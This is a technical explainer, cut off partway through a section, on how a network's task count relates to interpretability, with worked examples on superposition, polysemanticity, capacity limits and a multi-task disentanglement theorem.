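# How the number of tasks a neural network learns affects how hard it is to interpret

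## What is being counted, and what "hard to interpret" means

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are right. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses, so interpretability research tries to work it out afterwards. Mechanistic interpretability does this by examining the network's internal computation instead of only comparing inputs with outputs.

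The fullest explanations so far cover narrow models, networks that have learned one task or a few related ones, such as adding two numbers. Large language models, which people most want to understand, are general models, and each has learned a very large number of tasks. This raises two questions. The first is whether a network's internals become harder to explain as its task count, the number of distinct tasks it learns, grows. The second is how well a method's success on a narrow model, such as a network that adds, predicts its success on a general one, such as a language model. Even a firm result about going from one task to ten might not answer the second question, because a language model also differs from an adding network in size, training data and usually architecture.

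Both parts are vaguer than they look, because "number of tasks" and "hard to interpret" each cover several things.

### Neurons, features and circuits

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and usually passes it through a simple function, often a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. A layer of 100 neurons gives 100 activations, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a 100-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as equal parts of neuron 3 and neuron 8. Reading along a direction means summing the layer's activations using the weights in that mixture.

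A person could build by hand a small network that reads two positive numbers, x and y, and a cue to either "add" or "multiply". One neuron, S, computes x + y, and another, D, computes x − y. D has no ReLU, so it can be negative. When the cue is "add", the network outputs S. When the cue is "multiply", later layers compute (S² − D²)/4, which equals xy.

The sum is a feature here, meaning a property of the input that the network represents and uses. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes both conditions in its definition. A feature's activation must predict that some concept is present, and it must also causally affect the behaviour that goes with the concept. Both tasks use the sum, so this is a case of feature sharing.

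A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a given behaviour. Addition's circuit contains S, and multiplication's contains S, D and the squaring step. Researchers test whether a part belongs to a circuit by ablation, which means switching the part off and seeing which behaviours get worse. Setting D to zero breaks only multiplication, but setting S to zero breaks both tasks. Nobody can therefore remove addition from this network without damaging multiplication, which is called circuit entanglement.

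A different network could give exactly the same answers with no entanglement. It could compute x + y for addition and, for multiplication, use separate neurons to represent log x and log y, add them, and exponentiate the sum. Removing either task would then leave the other unaffected. Checking outputs cannot show which of the two designs a network uses.

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers (the architecture behind language models) on arithmetic modulo 97, where only the remainder after division by 97 counts. Networks of this kind turn each number into cosine and sine waves and add using trigonometric identities. The networks that learned addition relied on a few wave frequencies, while those that learned multiplication used all the frequencies about equally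 and relied mainly on the cosines. Each network learned only one operation, so the contrast suggests that the two tasks favour different features but doesn't show what one network does when it has to learn both.

We know where the features are represented in the hand-built network, but in a trained network we have to find them. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary, usually several times bigger than the layer. Training minimizes the error in reconstructing the activations plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in use. The penalty pushes most entries to zero on any given input. Researchers then look at what activates each entry and try to name it. This method assumes that activations really are sums of a few feature directions. Even where that holds,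 Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the network may not use a dictionary entry just because the entry is easy to describe.

### Three meanings of "number of tasks"

A task is one input-output mapping that a network learns to perform. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) uses nearly this definition and notes that N kinds of input and K kinds of output give N × K possible tasks. A network's task count can therefore increase in quite different ways, such as by adding kinds of input or kinds of output.

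The number of tasks can go up because the network computes several outputs from the same input. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained transformers with a shared body and separate output stages, called heads, to compute both the sum and the product of a pair of numbers modulo 97. Another version added a third head for x² + y². The survey *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024) gives a more everyday example, a network that labels the regions of a photograph and estimates how far away they are.

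The number of tasks can also grow because a cue selects among several rules. The small network above works this way, and so does the input format of Furuta and colleagues, who put a token for the operation between the two numbers. Each input has only one right answer, so the network has to either route the numbers to the right rule or compute every answer and discard all but one.

Finally, tasks can have unrelated kinds of input. The multi-task survey mentions detecting pedestrians and recognising traffic signs, each with its own examples and labels. It also describes an intermediate case, recognising handwritten digits and licence-plate digits, where the images differ but the ten possible answers are the same. In the most extreme case, two tasks share only the network's weights.

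A finding about one of these may not apply to another. Ten functions of the same x and y might all use the same few features, while ten unrelated tasks might each use a separate set.

Language models fit none of the three neatly. Formally, a language model has one task, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Wei, in *Six intuitions about large language models*, calls this "massively multi-task learning" because different predictions take different abilities. Preferring "Copenhagen" to "London" after "The capital of Denmark is" takes knowledge of the world, and finishing "3 + 8 + 4 =" takes arithmetic. Other sentences take translation or a sense of whether a film review is favourable. Many of the predictions are odder, such as when to put a comma after a date. Wei treats the model's overall error as a weighted average of its errors on an enormous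 number of such tasks.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) takes the same view and draws on a 2023 proposal by Michaud and colleagues that language modelling consists of many discrete skills, or "quanta". Under this proposal, each skill is either learned or not learned, and the model's overall performance improves smoothly because it learns them one at a time. Nobody has a list of the quanta. Researchers have to discover them after training, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that the quanta they find often fail to match any skill a person would recognise. The proposal also typically treats the skills as independent, which seems wrong for abilities that build on one another. An experimenter with a small network knows exactly how many tasks it learns, but for a language model the most anyone can say is that the number is very large.

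### Mixed neurons, clean directions

A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Polysemantic neurons alone don't prove that a network's features have become tangled together, as the small network shows.

Suppose an investigator varies x alone, then y alone, and watches S and D. Both neurons respond to both numbers, so they look mixed. Yet x is sitting in the layer in perfect condition, as (S + D)/2, and y is there as (S − D)/2. These two directions are at right angles, and reading one picks up nothing of the other. The neurons are mixed and the directions are clean. (An investigator who had thought of "sum" as a possible feature would have called S monosemantic in the first place. Part of what makes a neuron look mixed is the list of concepts one brings to it.)

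Shi and colleagues illustrate the general point with a rotation. If two neurons each represent one feature and the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. The feature directions stay at right angles, and rotating them back loses nothing. Whether a network has a reason to align its features with its neurons depends on the layer. Barez and colleagues explain that a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neuron axes a special status. In a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, nothing singles out those axes, so mixed neurons are to be expected there.

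Brains seem to work similarly. According to *The geometry of cognition* (2026), a review of recordings from neural populations, neurons with mixed responses can still support separate and sometimes nearly perpendicular readouts for what an animal senses, remembers and decides. Xu also reports near-perpendicular output heads for sum and product, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each head has more than 12,000 weights and two random lists of that length are almost always nearly perpendicular. The heads were also nearly perpendicular throughout training.

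Superposition, by contrast, means representing more features than there are dimensions. A 100-dimensional space fits at most 100 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network represents more than 100 features in it, some of their directions must overlap. Reading one feature then picks up a little of another, an error called interference.

Overlap between features often does little harm when the features are rare. Let x and y each run from 0 to 96, with all pairs equally likely, and suppose a network needs to flag "x is 0" and "y is 0". It can store both flags in a single number h, adding 1 for the first and subtracting 1 for the second. A ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets the rest to 0, recovers the first flag from h, and a ReLU applied to −h recovers the second. This fails on only one of the 9,409 pairs, where both numbers are 0 and the flags cancel. Shi and colleagues analyze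 the general case, in which each feature is independently present with probability p. The ReLU readouts account for 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance in each flag, which is about 99% here. A linear readout accounts for at most half, however rare the features are. The harm done by an overlap therefore depends on how rare the features are and on how later layers read them. Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022, using a toy model of superposition, that training can find arrangements like this on its own.

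Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. If a layer holds more features than it has neurons, some neurons must serve several features, so superposition produces polysemanticity. But polysemanticity can also occur without superposition, as with S and D, which look polysemantic even though they are two neurons holding only two features. Barez and colleagues also cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose although there were enough neurons for every feature, and they add that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. The difference matters a lot in practice because a change of coordinates can completely undo a rotation but cannot make superposed features all perpendicular to one another. If neurons became more polysemantic as a network learned more tasks, we could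 not tell from that alone whether rotation or superposition was responsible.

### Four things "harder to interpret" can mean

**Individual neurons lose their single meaning.** The usual measure starts from the inputs that activate a neuron most. In the automated version that *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes, a language model writes a description of what those inputs share, and a second step tests how well the description predicts the neuron's activations. Averaging over neurons gives a score for the network. Images can be scored without a written description. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores a neuron by how similar its strongly activating images are to one another. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) sorts a neuron's image patches into clusters.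 It gives examples of one neuron whose patches form two distinct groups of roughly equal size and another that responds only to dog faces.

All of these scores depend on a second model's judgments, and the choice of that model affects the results. In the clustering paper, two text encoders were used to rate 200 neurons for how different their meanings were, and the two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of only about 0.21.

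**Circuits for different tasks overlap.** Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measure this overlap in language models. For each example of a task, they estimate how much every part of the model contributes to the answer and keep the highest-scoring parts (the top 10% in the main experiments). A task's circuit consists of the parts kept in at least half of its examples. The overlap between two circuits is the number of parts in both divided by the number in at least one (the Jaccard index), which ranges from 0 to 1. They also ablate, or remove, circuits to measure a "specificity gap": the accuracy the model loses on a task when that task's circuit is removed, minus the average it loses on the same task when other tasks' circuits are removed. Since removing almost anything does some harm, they compare each circuit with a random set of parts of the same size and type.

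Circuit overlap and the specificity gap can lead to different conclusions about how much two tasks share. In the sum-and-difference network, if we count only the neurons S and D, addition's circuit is S and multiplication's is both S and D, so the overlap is one half. But ablating either circuit breaks both tasks, so the specificity gap is zero, as it would be if the circuits were identical.

**More rival explanations fit the same behaviour.** Someone who sees only a network's outputs cannot tell the logarithm design from the sum-and-difference design. In very small networks, such as those that compute logic gates, researchers can search for every candidate circuit and count them. In large networks, they can at best compare methods. Li and Subramani used two standard methods to extract circuits for the same task in the same model, and the results overlapped by only 0.23 on average. Circuits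 that one of those methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A published circuit can therefore depend more on the extraction method than on the task. Flaws in the methods may cause some of the disagreement, so it is not a reliable count of rival explanations.

**The complete explanation gets longer.** In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) score an explanation by its length and by the length of the corrections needed to recover what the model actually does. Among explanations whose error is tolerable, the best is the shortest. They concede that there is no universal measure of length, because it depends on what the reader already knows.

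Formal proofs offer a stricter proxy for interpretability. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) turns explanations of 151 small transformers into proofs that each network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Proofs that drew on less understanding of the mechanism tended to be longer. But shorter proofs also gave looser guarantees, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) judges an explanation by whether it improves the trade-off between proof length and tightness of the guarantee, not by brevity alone.

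The total length of an explanation will nearly always rise with the number of tasks, if only because there is more behaviour to cover, so length per task is more informative. Sharing parts between tasks makes a network easier to interpret in one sense and harder in another. A part that two tasks share needs explaining only once, which shortens the full explanation, but it also stops anyone from removing one task and leaving the other intact.

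## Mathematical arguments that more tasks crowd a network

The simplest reason to expect extra tasks to make a network harder to interpret is that a layer has limited room for features. Each new task needs some features that earlier tasks did not, so in a layer of fixed width the feature directions eventually have to overlap. The mathematics behind this comes from small models whose features researchers choose in advance, and it is exact for those models. But it is about features, and the original papers mostly leave out the steps that connect features to tasks.

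### Compressing and recovering a list of features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network that does nothing except squeeze a list of numbers into a smaller space and then recover it. The input x is a list of n feature values. A matrix W turns it into a shorter list of m activations, h = Wx. The same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, written Wᵀ, expands h back to n numbers. Adding a list of offsets b and applying a ReLU gives the reconstruction:

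x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, and the entries of WᵀW measure how much each pair of directions overlaps. If all the directions had length one and were perpendicular, WᵀW would return x unchanged, but that is impossible when n is larger than m.

Training minimizes the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance and summed over features and inputs:

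L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ sets how much a mistake on feature i adds to the loss. The researchers also varied the sparsity, S. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the other features.

When a network with two dimensions was given five features of unequal importance, the number it stored depended on how sparse the features were. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and did not store the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions and left out the fifth. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU stored only as many features as it had dimensions at every level of sparsity.

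A network can store the flags "x is 0" and "y is 0" in a single number, as +1 and −1, and this works much better when the flags are sparse, meaning rarely on. Shi and colleagues calculate the expected error when each flag is independently on with probability p. A network that drops one flag makes a mistake whenever that flag is on, so its expected error is p. A network that keeps both makes two mistakes whenever both are on, so its expected error is 2p². Keeping both is better whenever p is below one half, and at p = 1/97 the error is about 48 times smaller.

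The same thing happens with more features. As sparsity rises, inputs with at most one active feature account for most of the loss, and on those inputs the ReLU removes any negative overlap. Elhage and colleagues found that as sparsity or importance varied, a feature switched abruptly between being absent, overlapping with others and having a dimension to itself.

### From features to tasks

The toy model does not include tasks, but we can apply it to them by assuming that new tasks bring new features, so n rises while m stays the same. We also assume that the network performs one task at a time. A task's private features, which no other task uses, are then zero whenever another task is running. More tasks therefore make each private feature rarer, which seems to make overlap less harmful.

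The idea that more tasks make overlap less harmful is an inference from Elhage and colleagues' model, not a claim they make. Their closest remark is about mixture-of-experts models, which switch on only some blocks of neurons for each input. They point out that German-specific neurons don't need to activate on French text. The inference also needs a correction.

Suppose that T tasks are equally common, and that each private feature is on with probability q while its task runs. Two private features of the same task could share one dimension, as the flags do. Dropping one of them adds q/T to the expected loss, and keeping both adds 2q²/T. Both losses fall as T grows, but their ratio stays at 2q, so the number of tasks doesn't affect whether these two features should overlap. Private features of different tasks are never on together, so they can share a dimension without adding any loss. The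 rarity that comes from adding tasks therefore has little effect by itself. Overlap adds less loss because the tasks exclude one another, and we should expect it to form mainly between features of different tasks.

When Elhage and colleagues made sets of features always appear together, the network placed the members of each set nearly at right angles, even though the network as a whole was in superposition. When only one member of a set could appear at a time, the network tended to give the members overlapping directions, and opposite ones where possible. If the features of a task behave like a set that appears together, a researcher who looks only at that task's inputs will find directions that barely overlap, and will see the overlap only by comparing tasks. Elhage and colleagues warn that finding such directions on a limited set of inputs is not enough to support claims about everything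 a network might do.

In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) stored many separate models in a single set of weights and could still retrieve each one. Elhage and colleagues describe this as superposition between sets of highly correlated features.

Features can share dimensions without error only up to a limit, because a space of m dimensions holds at most 2m directions of which no two form an acute angle. With more features than that, some overlaps must be positive, and a ReLU alone no longer removes the error, even when only one feature is active. The offsets in b can cut off small positive errors, but they also weaken the real signals. None of this applies to tasks that run simultaneously, such as several outputs computed from the same input, because their features are active at the same time.

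### Dividing up the dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat dimensions as a budget. They define the capacity of feature i, whose direction is Wᵢ, as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator adds up the feature's overlaps with every feature, including itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. In a pair of opposites each feature has 1/2, and in the pentagon each has 2/5. The capacities cannot add up to more than m, the number of dimensions, so if n features all count equally, each gets at most m/n on average.

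In the best division of capacity, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a full dimension if adding capacity would reduce the loss by more than that amount right up to the point where the dimension is full. If even the first bit of capacity would reduce the loss by less, the feature gets none.

Scherlis and colleagues solved the case of a network that must output a weighted sum of the squares of independent inputs. Sharing dimensions helps in this case only if the inputs have a kurtosis above 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis is high when most values are near zero and a few are large. If the kurtosis is k and the marginal value of capacity is λ, features with weights above λ get their own dimensions, those with weights between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ share dimensions, and those with weights below 2λ/(k − 1) get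 none.

Their formula also suggests that learning more tasks, performed one at a time, would widen the range in which sharing helps. If a feature has an average of zero and is active in only one of T tasks, its kurtosis is T times as high as if it were always active. For a feature that follows a bell curve when active, the range is empty with one task but runs from about 0.07λ to λ with ten. This is again an inference, and it goes beyond the model, which assumes that features vary independently, because features used by only one task switch on and off together.

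A feature that every task uses is always in use, so errors on it add more to the network's loss than errors on a feature that only one task uses, even if both matter equally when in use. We therefore expect shared features to get their own dimensions, and features specific to one task to overlap or disappear. If they disappear, the network does the rarer tasks badly, so a crowded network can perform worse without being harder to interpret.

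### Chance collisions, and a worked example

Lecomte and colleagues found that neurons can become polysemantic without any crowding, an effect called incidental polysemanticity. As Shi and colleagues describe, the weights are random before training, so each feature happens to connect most strongly to some neuron. If training favours few active neurons, that connection grows while the feature's other connections fade, until a single neuron represents the feature. If two features happen to connect most strongly to the same neuron, it can end up representing both.

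By symmetry, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting out on the same neuron in a network with m neurons. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is n(n − 1)/(2m). Not all of them last. In the simplest version, a neuron can carry one feature as a positive value and another as a negative value, so only the roughly half of collisions where the starting weights have opposite signs survive.

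In this example, which uses invented numbers, a layer has 1,000 neurons and each task uses 30 features. In the main case, all tasks share 20 features and each has 10 that no other task uses, so T tasks need 20 + 10T features. The extreme cases show how much the result depends on these numbers.

| Tasks | 20 shared features, 10 private per task | All 30 shared | All 30 private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 features, 0.4 collisions | 30 features, 0.4 collisions | 30 features, 0.4 collisions |
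| 10 | 120 features, 7 collisions | 30 features, 0.4 collisions | 300 features, 45 collisions |
| 100 | 1,020 features, more than the neurons | 30 features, 0.4 collisions | 3,000 features, more than the neurons |

In the main case, the expected number of collisions rises about sixteenfold between one task and ten, because it grows with roughly the square of the number of features. With ten tasks, the layer is still nearly 90% empty. Superposition becomes unavoidable only after the 98th task, which brings the total to exactly 1,000 features. If tasks share no features, it becomes unavoidable at the 34th task, and if they share all their features, even the hundredth task adds no features.

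Going slightly over the limit does little harm. With 1,020 features, 980 could each have their own neuron while the other 40 shared 20 neurons in pairs. But at 1,000 tasks there would be 10,020 features, and their average capacity could not exceed about 0.1.

Which features collide also matters. Of the 7 expected collisions with ten tasks, about 4.5 are between private features of different tasks. Those features never appear together, so training puts little pressure on the network to separate them. The neurons involved would look polysemantic to someone who scanned all the data, but each would have one meaning within any single task. Another 2 or so collisions are between a shared and a private feature, which can be active on the same input, so training would put some pressure on the network to separate them.

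### Computing takes more room than storing

Storing features takes very little room if they only have to be recoverable and only a few are active at once, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But tasks require a network to compute new features from old ones, which takes much more room.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proved the first lower bounds on the network size needed to compute in superposition. In one of its test problems, a network computes n outputs, each indicating whether two particular inputs are both on (a logical AND). Suppose one architecture must be able to produce these outputs in any order, with only its weights determining the order. There are n! orders, and each needs a different setting of the weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(n!) bits,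 which is of order n log n. A layer of m neurons that reads from m others has m² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m must be at least of order √(n log n). Equivalently, m neurons can compute at most of order m²/log m outputs. The result still holds if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction, below one half, of the relevant inputs.

For 1,000 neurons, m²/log₂m is about 100,000, or about 100 outputs per neuron. If every task needed 10 outputs of its own, the network would have room for roughly 10,000 tasks. This estimate is very rough because the bound doesn't specify constant factors.

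Adler and Shavit also show how to get close to the limit. Each AND gets its own small random set of neurons. Every neuron in the set receives both inputs, a and b, and computes ReLU(a + b − 1), which is positive only if both are on. The sets overlap, so individual neurons are sometimes active when they shouldn't be, but averaging over a set and applying a threshold recovers the right answer. This takes of order √n log n neurons when at most two inputs are on. The required number of neurons grows exponentially with the number of inputs that are on together.

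The lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any collection of n outputs from a large family, and a particular collection may need a far smaller network, as Shi and colleagues explain. For example, Hänni and colleagues (2024) designed a single layer that computes the AND of every pair of inputs. For d inputs, that makes d(d − 1)/2 outputs, but the layer's width is only of order √d, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is below Adler and Shavit's bound for that many outputs. A collection that follows a simple rule can therefore be computed with few neurons, much as the hundredth task in the table took up no extra room if it brought no new features.

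The published limits also differ for deeper networks. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares two of them. In a network of width m, Hänni and colleagues can imitate logic circuits of width about m^1.5, while Adler and Shavit reach nearly m² by applying a threshold after each stage. Shi and colleagues don't think this difference in how the outputs are read can explain the gap alone, because the two results also concern different tasks and guarantee correct answers on different sets of inputs.

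*Circuits in Superposition 2 Now with Less Wrong Math* comes closest to giving a limit on the number of tasks themselves. It treats each task as a small network with c neurons per layer and packs T of them into a large network with m neurons per layer. If z of them run at once, T is at most about m²/(z²c²), ignoring logarithmic factors. With m = 1,000 and c = 10, up to 10,000 circuits fit if they run one at a time, compared with 100 if each had its own neurons. If ten run at once, the limit falls to 100 and superposition gains nothing. The post corrects an earlier one, *Circuits in Superposition*, which was wrong about how errors build up over several layers. Both conclude that the total number of weights sets the limit, not the number of neurons.

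This construction also shows that idle tasks add noise. An active circuit's signal leaks into idle circuits, whose weights are still in place, and returns as noise in the next layer. Performing one task at a time therefore helps less with computing than with storing.

The formula also overestimates how many circuits fit in networks of realistic size. *Rotations in Superposition* tested the construction with hand-coded weights and found that it worked when T(c/m)² was below about 0.004. For m = 1,000 and c = 10, that allows only 40 circuits, fewer than the 100 that fit without any superposition. At that threshold, the method would fit more circuits than is possible without superposition only if the large network were more than 250 times as wide as each circuit. Another design might do better, but we clearly can't infer much about small networks from the limits for very large ones.

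In several results, the number of features active at once matters much more than the total. According to *The Ball and the Box* (2026), when k features are active in m dimensions, a single readout picks up interference of order √(k/m). That is about 0.1 for 10 active features in 1,000 dimensions, regardless of how many others the layer could represent. It is harder to make every readout work on every allowed input. For purely linear readouts, Shi and colleagues report a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues that the width needed to do this grows nearly with the square of k but only with the logarithm of the total, as long as k is small compared with the total. Doubling the number of tasks therefore adds only a little to the width if the number active at once stays the same, but can nearly quadruple it if that number doubles too.

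### What training finds

Training may not find the weights that a proof shows to exist. The best evidence that it sometimes does comes from *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025), which trained small networks on logical formulas and found overlapping sets of neurons much like those in the hand-built design. These mixed neurons were the first effect of crowding. As the formulas got longer, the networks could no longer fit enough of the sets, and accuracy broke down. The networks did not seem to have an alternative method.

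Results from other experiments have been less clear. Shi and colleagues describe studies in which 50 neurons had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Braun and colleagues (2025) reported that such a network did better than one that computed 50 outputs perfectly and ignored the rest, and this looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the network's fixed wiring accidentally mixed the inputs into the target, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

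With the mixing removed, a network trained on ordinary squared error computes half of the outputs and drops the others. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) instead trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily. Each input then used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. Both networks had the same number of neurons and the same number of outputs to compute. Whether each neuron served many inputs depended on the loss function, so a count of features or tasks could not have predicted it.

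Hänni and colleagues showed that every pairwise AND can be read out from suitable random networks with no training. Finding the answer to a task in a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the task or uses the answer.

### Features that nobody has listed, and features that belong together

The toy models start from a known list of features, but nobody has such a list for a trained network, so the number of features per task and the fraction that tasks share are both guesses. In the table, ten tasks can have a total of 30 features or 300, depending on the fraction shared.

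The models also mostly assume that features are independent, and so treat any overlap between them as a nuisance. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why directions might overlap. A network can save space by using the same dimensions for topics that rarely come up together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, and an interpreter would like to undo this overlap. The days of the week may share dimensions because they form a cycle, and in that case the overlap carries information. Counting the days as seven independent features would exaggerate the crowding and miss the cyclic structure.

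Related tasks could have the same effect on the argument. A network that learns to name the day after a given day, and then the day before it, may need hardly any new features for the second task, because both tasks depend on the given day's position in the week. That position is a latent variable, a hidden quantity that the right answers depend on. One theorem predicts that enough tasks depending on the same latent variables force a network to learn a disentangled representation, in which each variable has its own direction.

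## Tasks that depend on the same hidden variables: a theorem and its tests

Many new tasks require no new features, contrary to what the crowding argument assumes. For example, whether a mango is ready to eat, whether it will keep for a week and whether it is worth its price might all depend on two latent variables, ripeness and size. A network that infers both from a photograph can answer all three questions, and it needs no new features to answer a fourth that depends on the same variables.

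*Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves the stronger result that, under certain conditions, a network that answers enough of these questions as well as possible must represent the latent variables in a form that is easy to read.

### What the theorem states

Each input starts as a point x with D coordinates, one per latent variable. A series of measurements is taken of x, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate. A fixed function then transforms each measurement, much as a camera turns a fruit's ripeness and size into pixels, and the network receives only the results. The function can be very nonlinear, but it must give different results for different points.

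From these measurements, the network answers N yes-or-no questions about x, all at once. The answer to question i is yes if

cᵢ · x > bᵢ

where cᵢ is a list of D weights, scaled to length one, and bᵢ is a threshold. Geometrically, each question has a flat boundary in the space of latent variables (a line if there are two of them), and the answer depends on which side of it x lies.

The theorem requires some noise and task boundaries that are flat in the latent variables, though they may look curved in the scrambled inputs. There must be at least as many tasks as latent variables, and the boundaries must span the space, meaning that moving x in any direction changes its distance from at least one of them. The network must also be optimal, so that each output is the correct probability of a yes given the measurements so far.

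If all this holds, the network's activations determine the best possible estimate of x. If the outputs also come from a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, then a weighted sum of activations closely approximates each latent variable. And if the boundaries are random and N is much larger than D, the directions for different variables become perpendicular, which makes the representation disentangled.

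### Why each answer reveals a distance

A confident answer means that x is probably far from the boundary, and an unsure one means that it is close. After t measurements, the best estimate of x is their average with the scrambling undone, and its uncertainty is σ/√t in every direction. If the estimate lies at distance k on the yes side of a boundary, the correct probability of a yes is Φ(k√t/σ), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Since Φ always rises, we can run it backwards and recover the distance from the probability:

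k = (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(probability)

Each task therefore gives one linear equation for the estimate, and D independent equations determine it. Vafidis and colleagues compare this to locating a phone from its distances to several masts.

For example, take two latent variables, x and y, with σ = 0.2 and four measurements, so the uncertainty is 0.1. One task is to decide whether 0.6x + 0.8y is above 0, and the network's output is 0.977. That corresponds to two standard deviations, so the estimate is 0.2 from the boundary, on the line 0.6x + 0.8y = 0.2. Many points lie on this line, including (0.2, 0.1) and (−0.2, 0.4). A network that learns only this task can discard the information that distinguishes them.

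The second task is to decide whether 0.8x − 0.6y is above 0, and the output is 0.841. That output corresponds to one standard deviation above 0, so 0.8x − 0.6y = 0.1. Only x = 0.2 and y = 0.1 satisfy both equations. The outputs for these two tasks therefore determine the right output for any further task. For example, a third task might be to decide whether x is above 0.1. Since x is 0.1 above that threshold, the right output is again 0.841.

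The choice of tasks matters as much as their number. If the added task had been to decide whether 0.6x + 0.8y is above 0.3, its boundary would have been parallel to the original one and its answer would have added no information. A hundred tasks with parallel boundaries still determine only one combination of x and y.

The example also shows why the theorem requires noise. Without noise, the correct probability is always 0 or 1, however far the point is from the boundary, so that distance can't be recovered from the outputs.

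This proof is mostly about the end of the network. If the outputs determine the latent variables, the activations that produce the outputs must determine them too, but earlier layers could still be tangled. The result about right angles applies to the inputs to the sigmoids, one per task. With only two tasks, the angles depend on the boundaries. If one boundary depends on x alone and the other is at 60 degrees to it, the directions for x and y are about 117 degrees apart. With many random boundaries, the directions are close to perpendicular. A trained network usually has learned weights between the hidden neurons and the sigmoids, so angles among the hidden neurons have to be measured.

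The theorem also doesn't pick out the variables a person would name. If the directions for ripeness and size are perpendicular and equally strong, so are the directions for any rotated pair, such as ripeness plus size and ripeness minus size. The network represents the space well, but an interpreter still has to choose which directions to use as axes.

### Experiments with two latent variables

Vafidis and colleagues tested the theorem on recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry their activations from one step to the next. Each network had 64 neurons and received 20 noisy measurements of a point defined by two latent variables. A fixed random network first scrambled each measurement into 40 numbers.

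The researchers then froze each trained network and fitted a linear readout to predict the latent variables from its activations. They divided the latent space into four quadrants, fitted the readout on three and tested it on the fourth. The median r², the share of variance that the readout explained, was 0.96 on the held-out quadrant and 0.97 when the readout was fitted on all four. Noise limits even a perfect network to about 0.976. The result shows that the network's map of the latent variables is regular enough for a readout fitted in some regions to work in another. It doesn't show that the network could handle unfamiliar inputs, because the network itself had trained on all four quadrants.

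Readout accuracy improved as the number of tasks grew, and the gap between seen and unseen quadrants narrowed. In recurrent networks, the angle between the directions for the two variables approached 90 degrees only when there were many more tasks than variables. In one-layer transformers modelled on GPT-2, an early language model, the angle was already close to 90 degrees with two tasks. The theorem guarantees right angles only for large numbers of tasks, and nobody has proved why the transformers needed so few.

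With more latent variables, the readouts were poor when there were fewer tasks than variables. Once there were as many tasks as variables, the readouts from transformers were almost perfect, while those from recurrent networks improved more gradually when there were many variables. The number of tasks needed therefore grew in proportion to the number of variables. This is encouraging because filling a high-dimensional space evenly with boundaries would take exponentially many tasks.

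Noise mattered in practice too. Recurrent networks trained without it did not form the two-dimensional map. With extra noise during training, three tasks gave as good a map as twelve tasks with less noise, even though task accuracy fell to the low 90s. The other conditions were less strict. When flat boundaries alternated with curved ones, such as a threshold on the product of x and y, r² on unseen quadrants was still 0.94.

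In both the recurrent networks and the transformers, individual neurons still responded to both latent variables, so they were not monosemantic. Both neurons in the hand-built sum-and-difference network similarly respond to both of its inputs.

### Adding tasks with five latent variables

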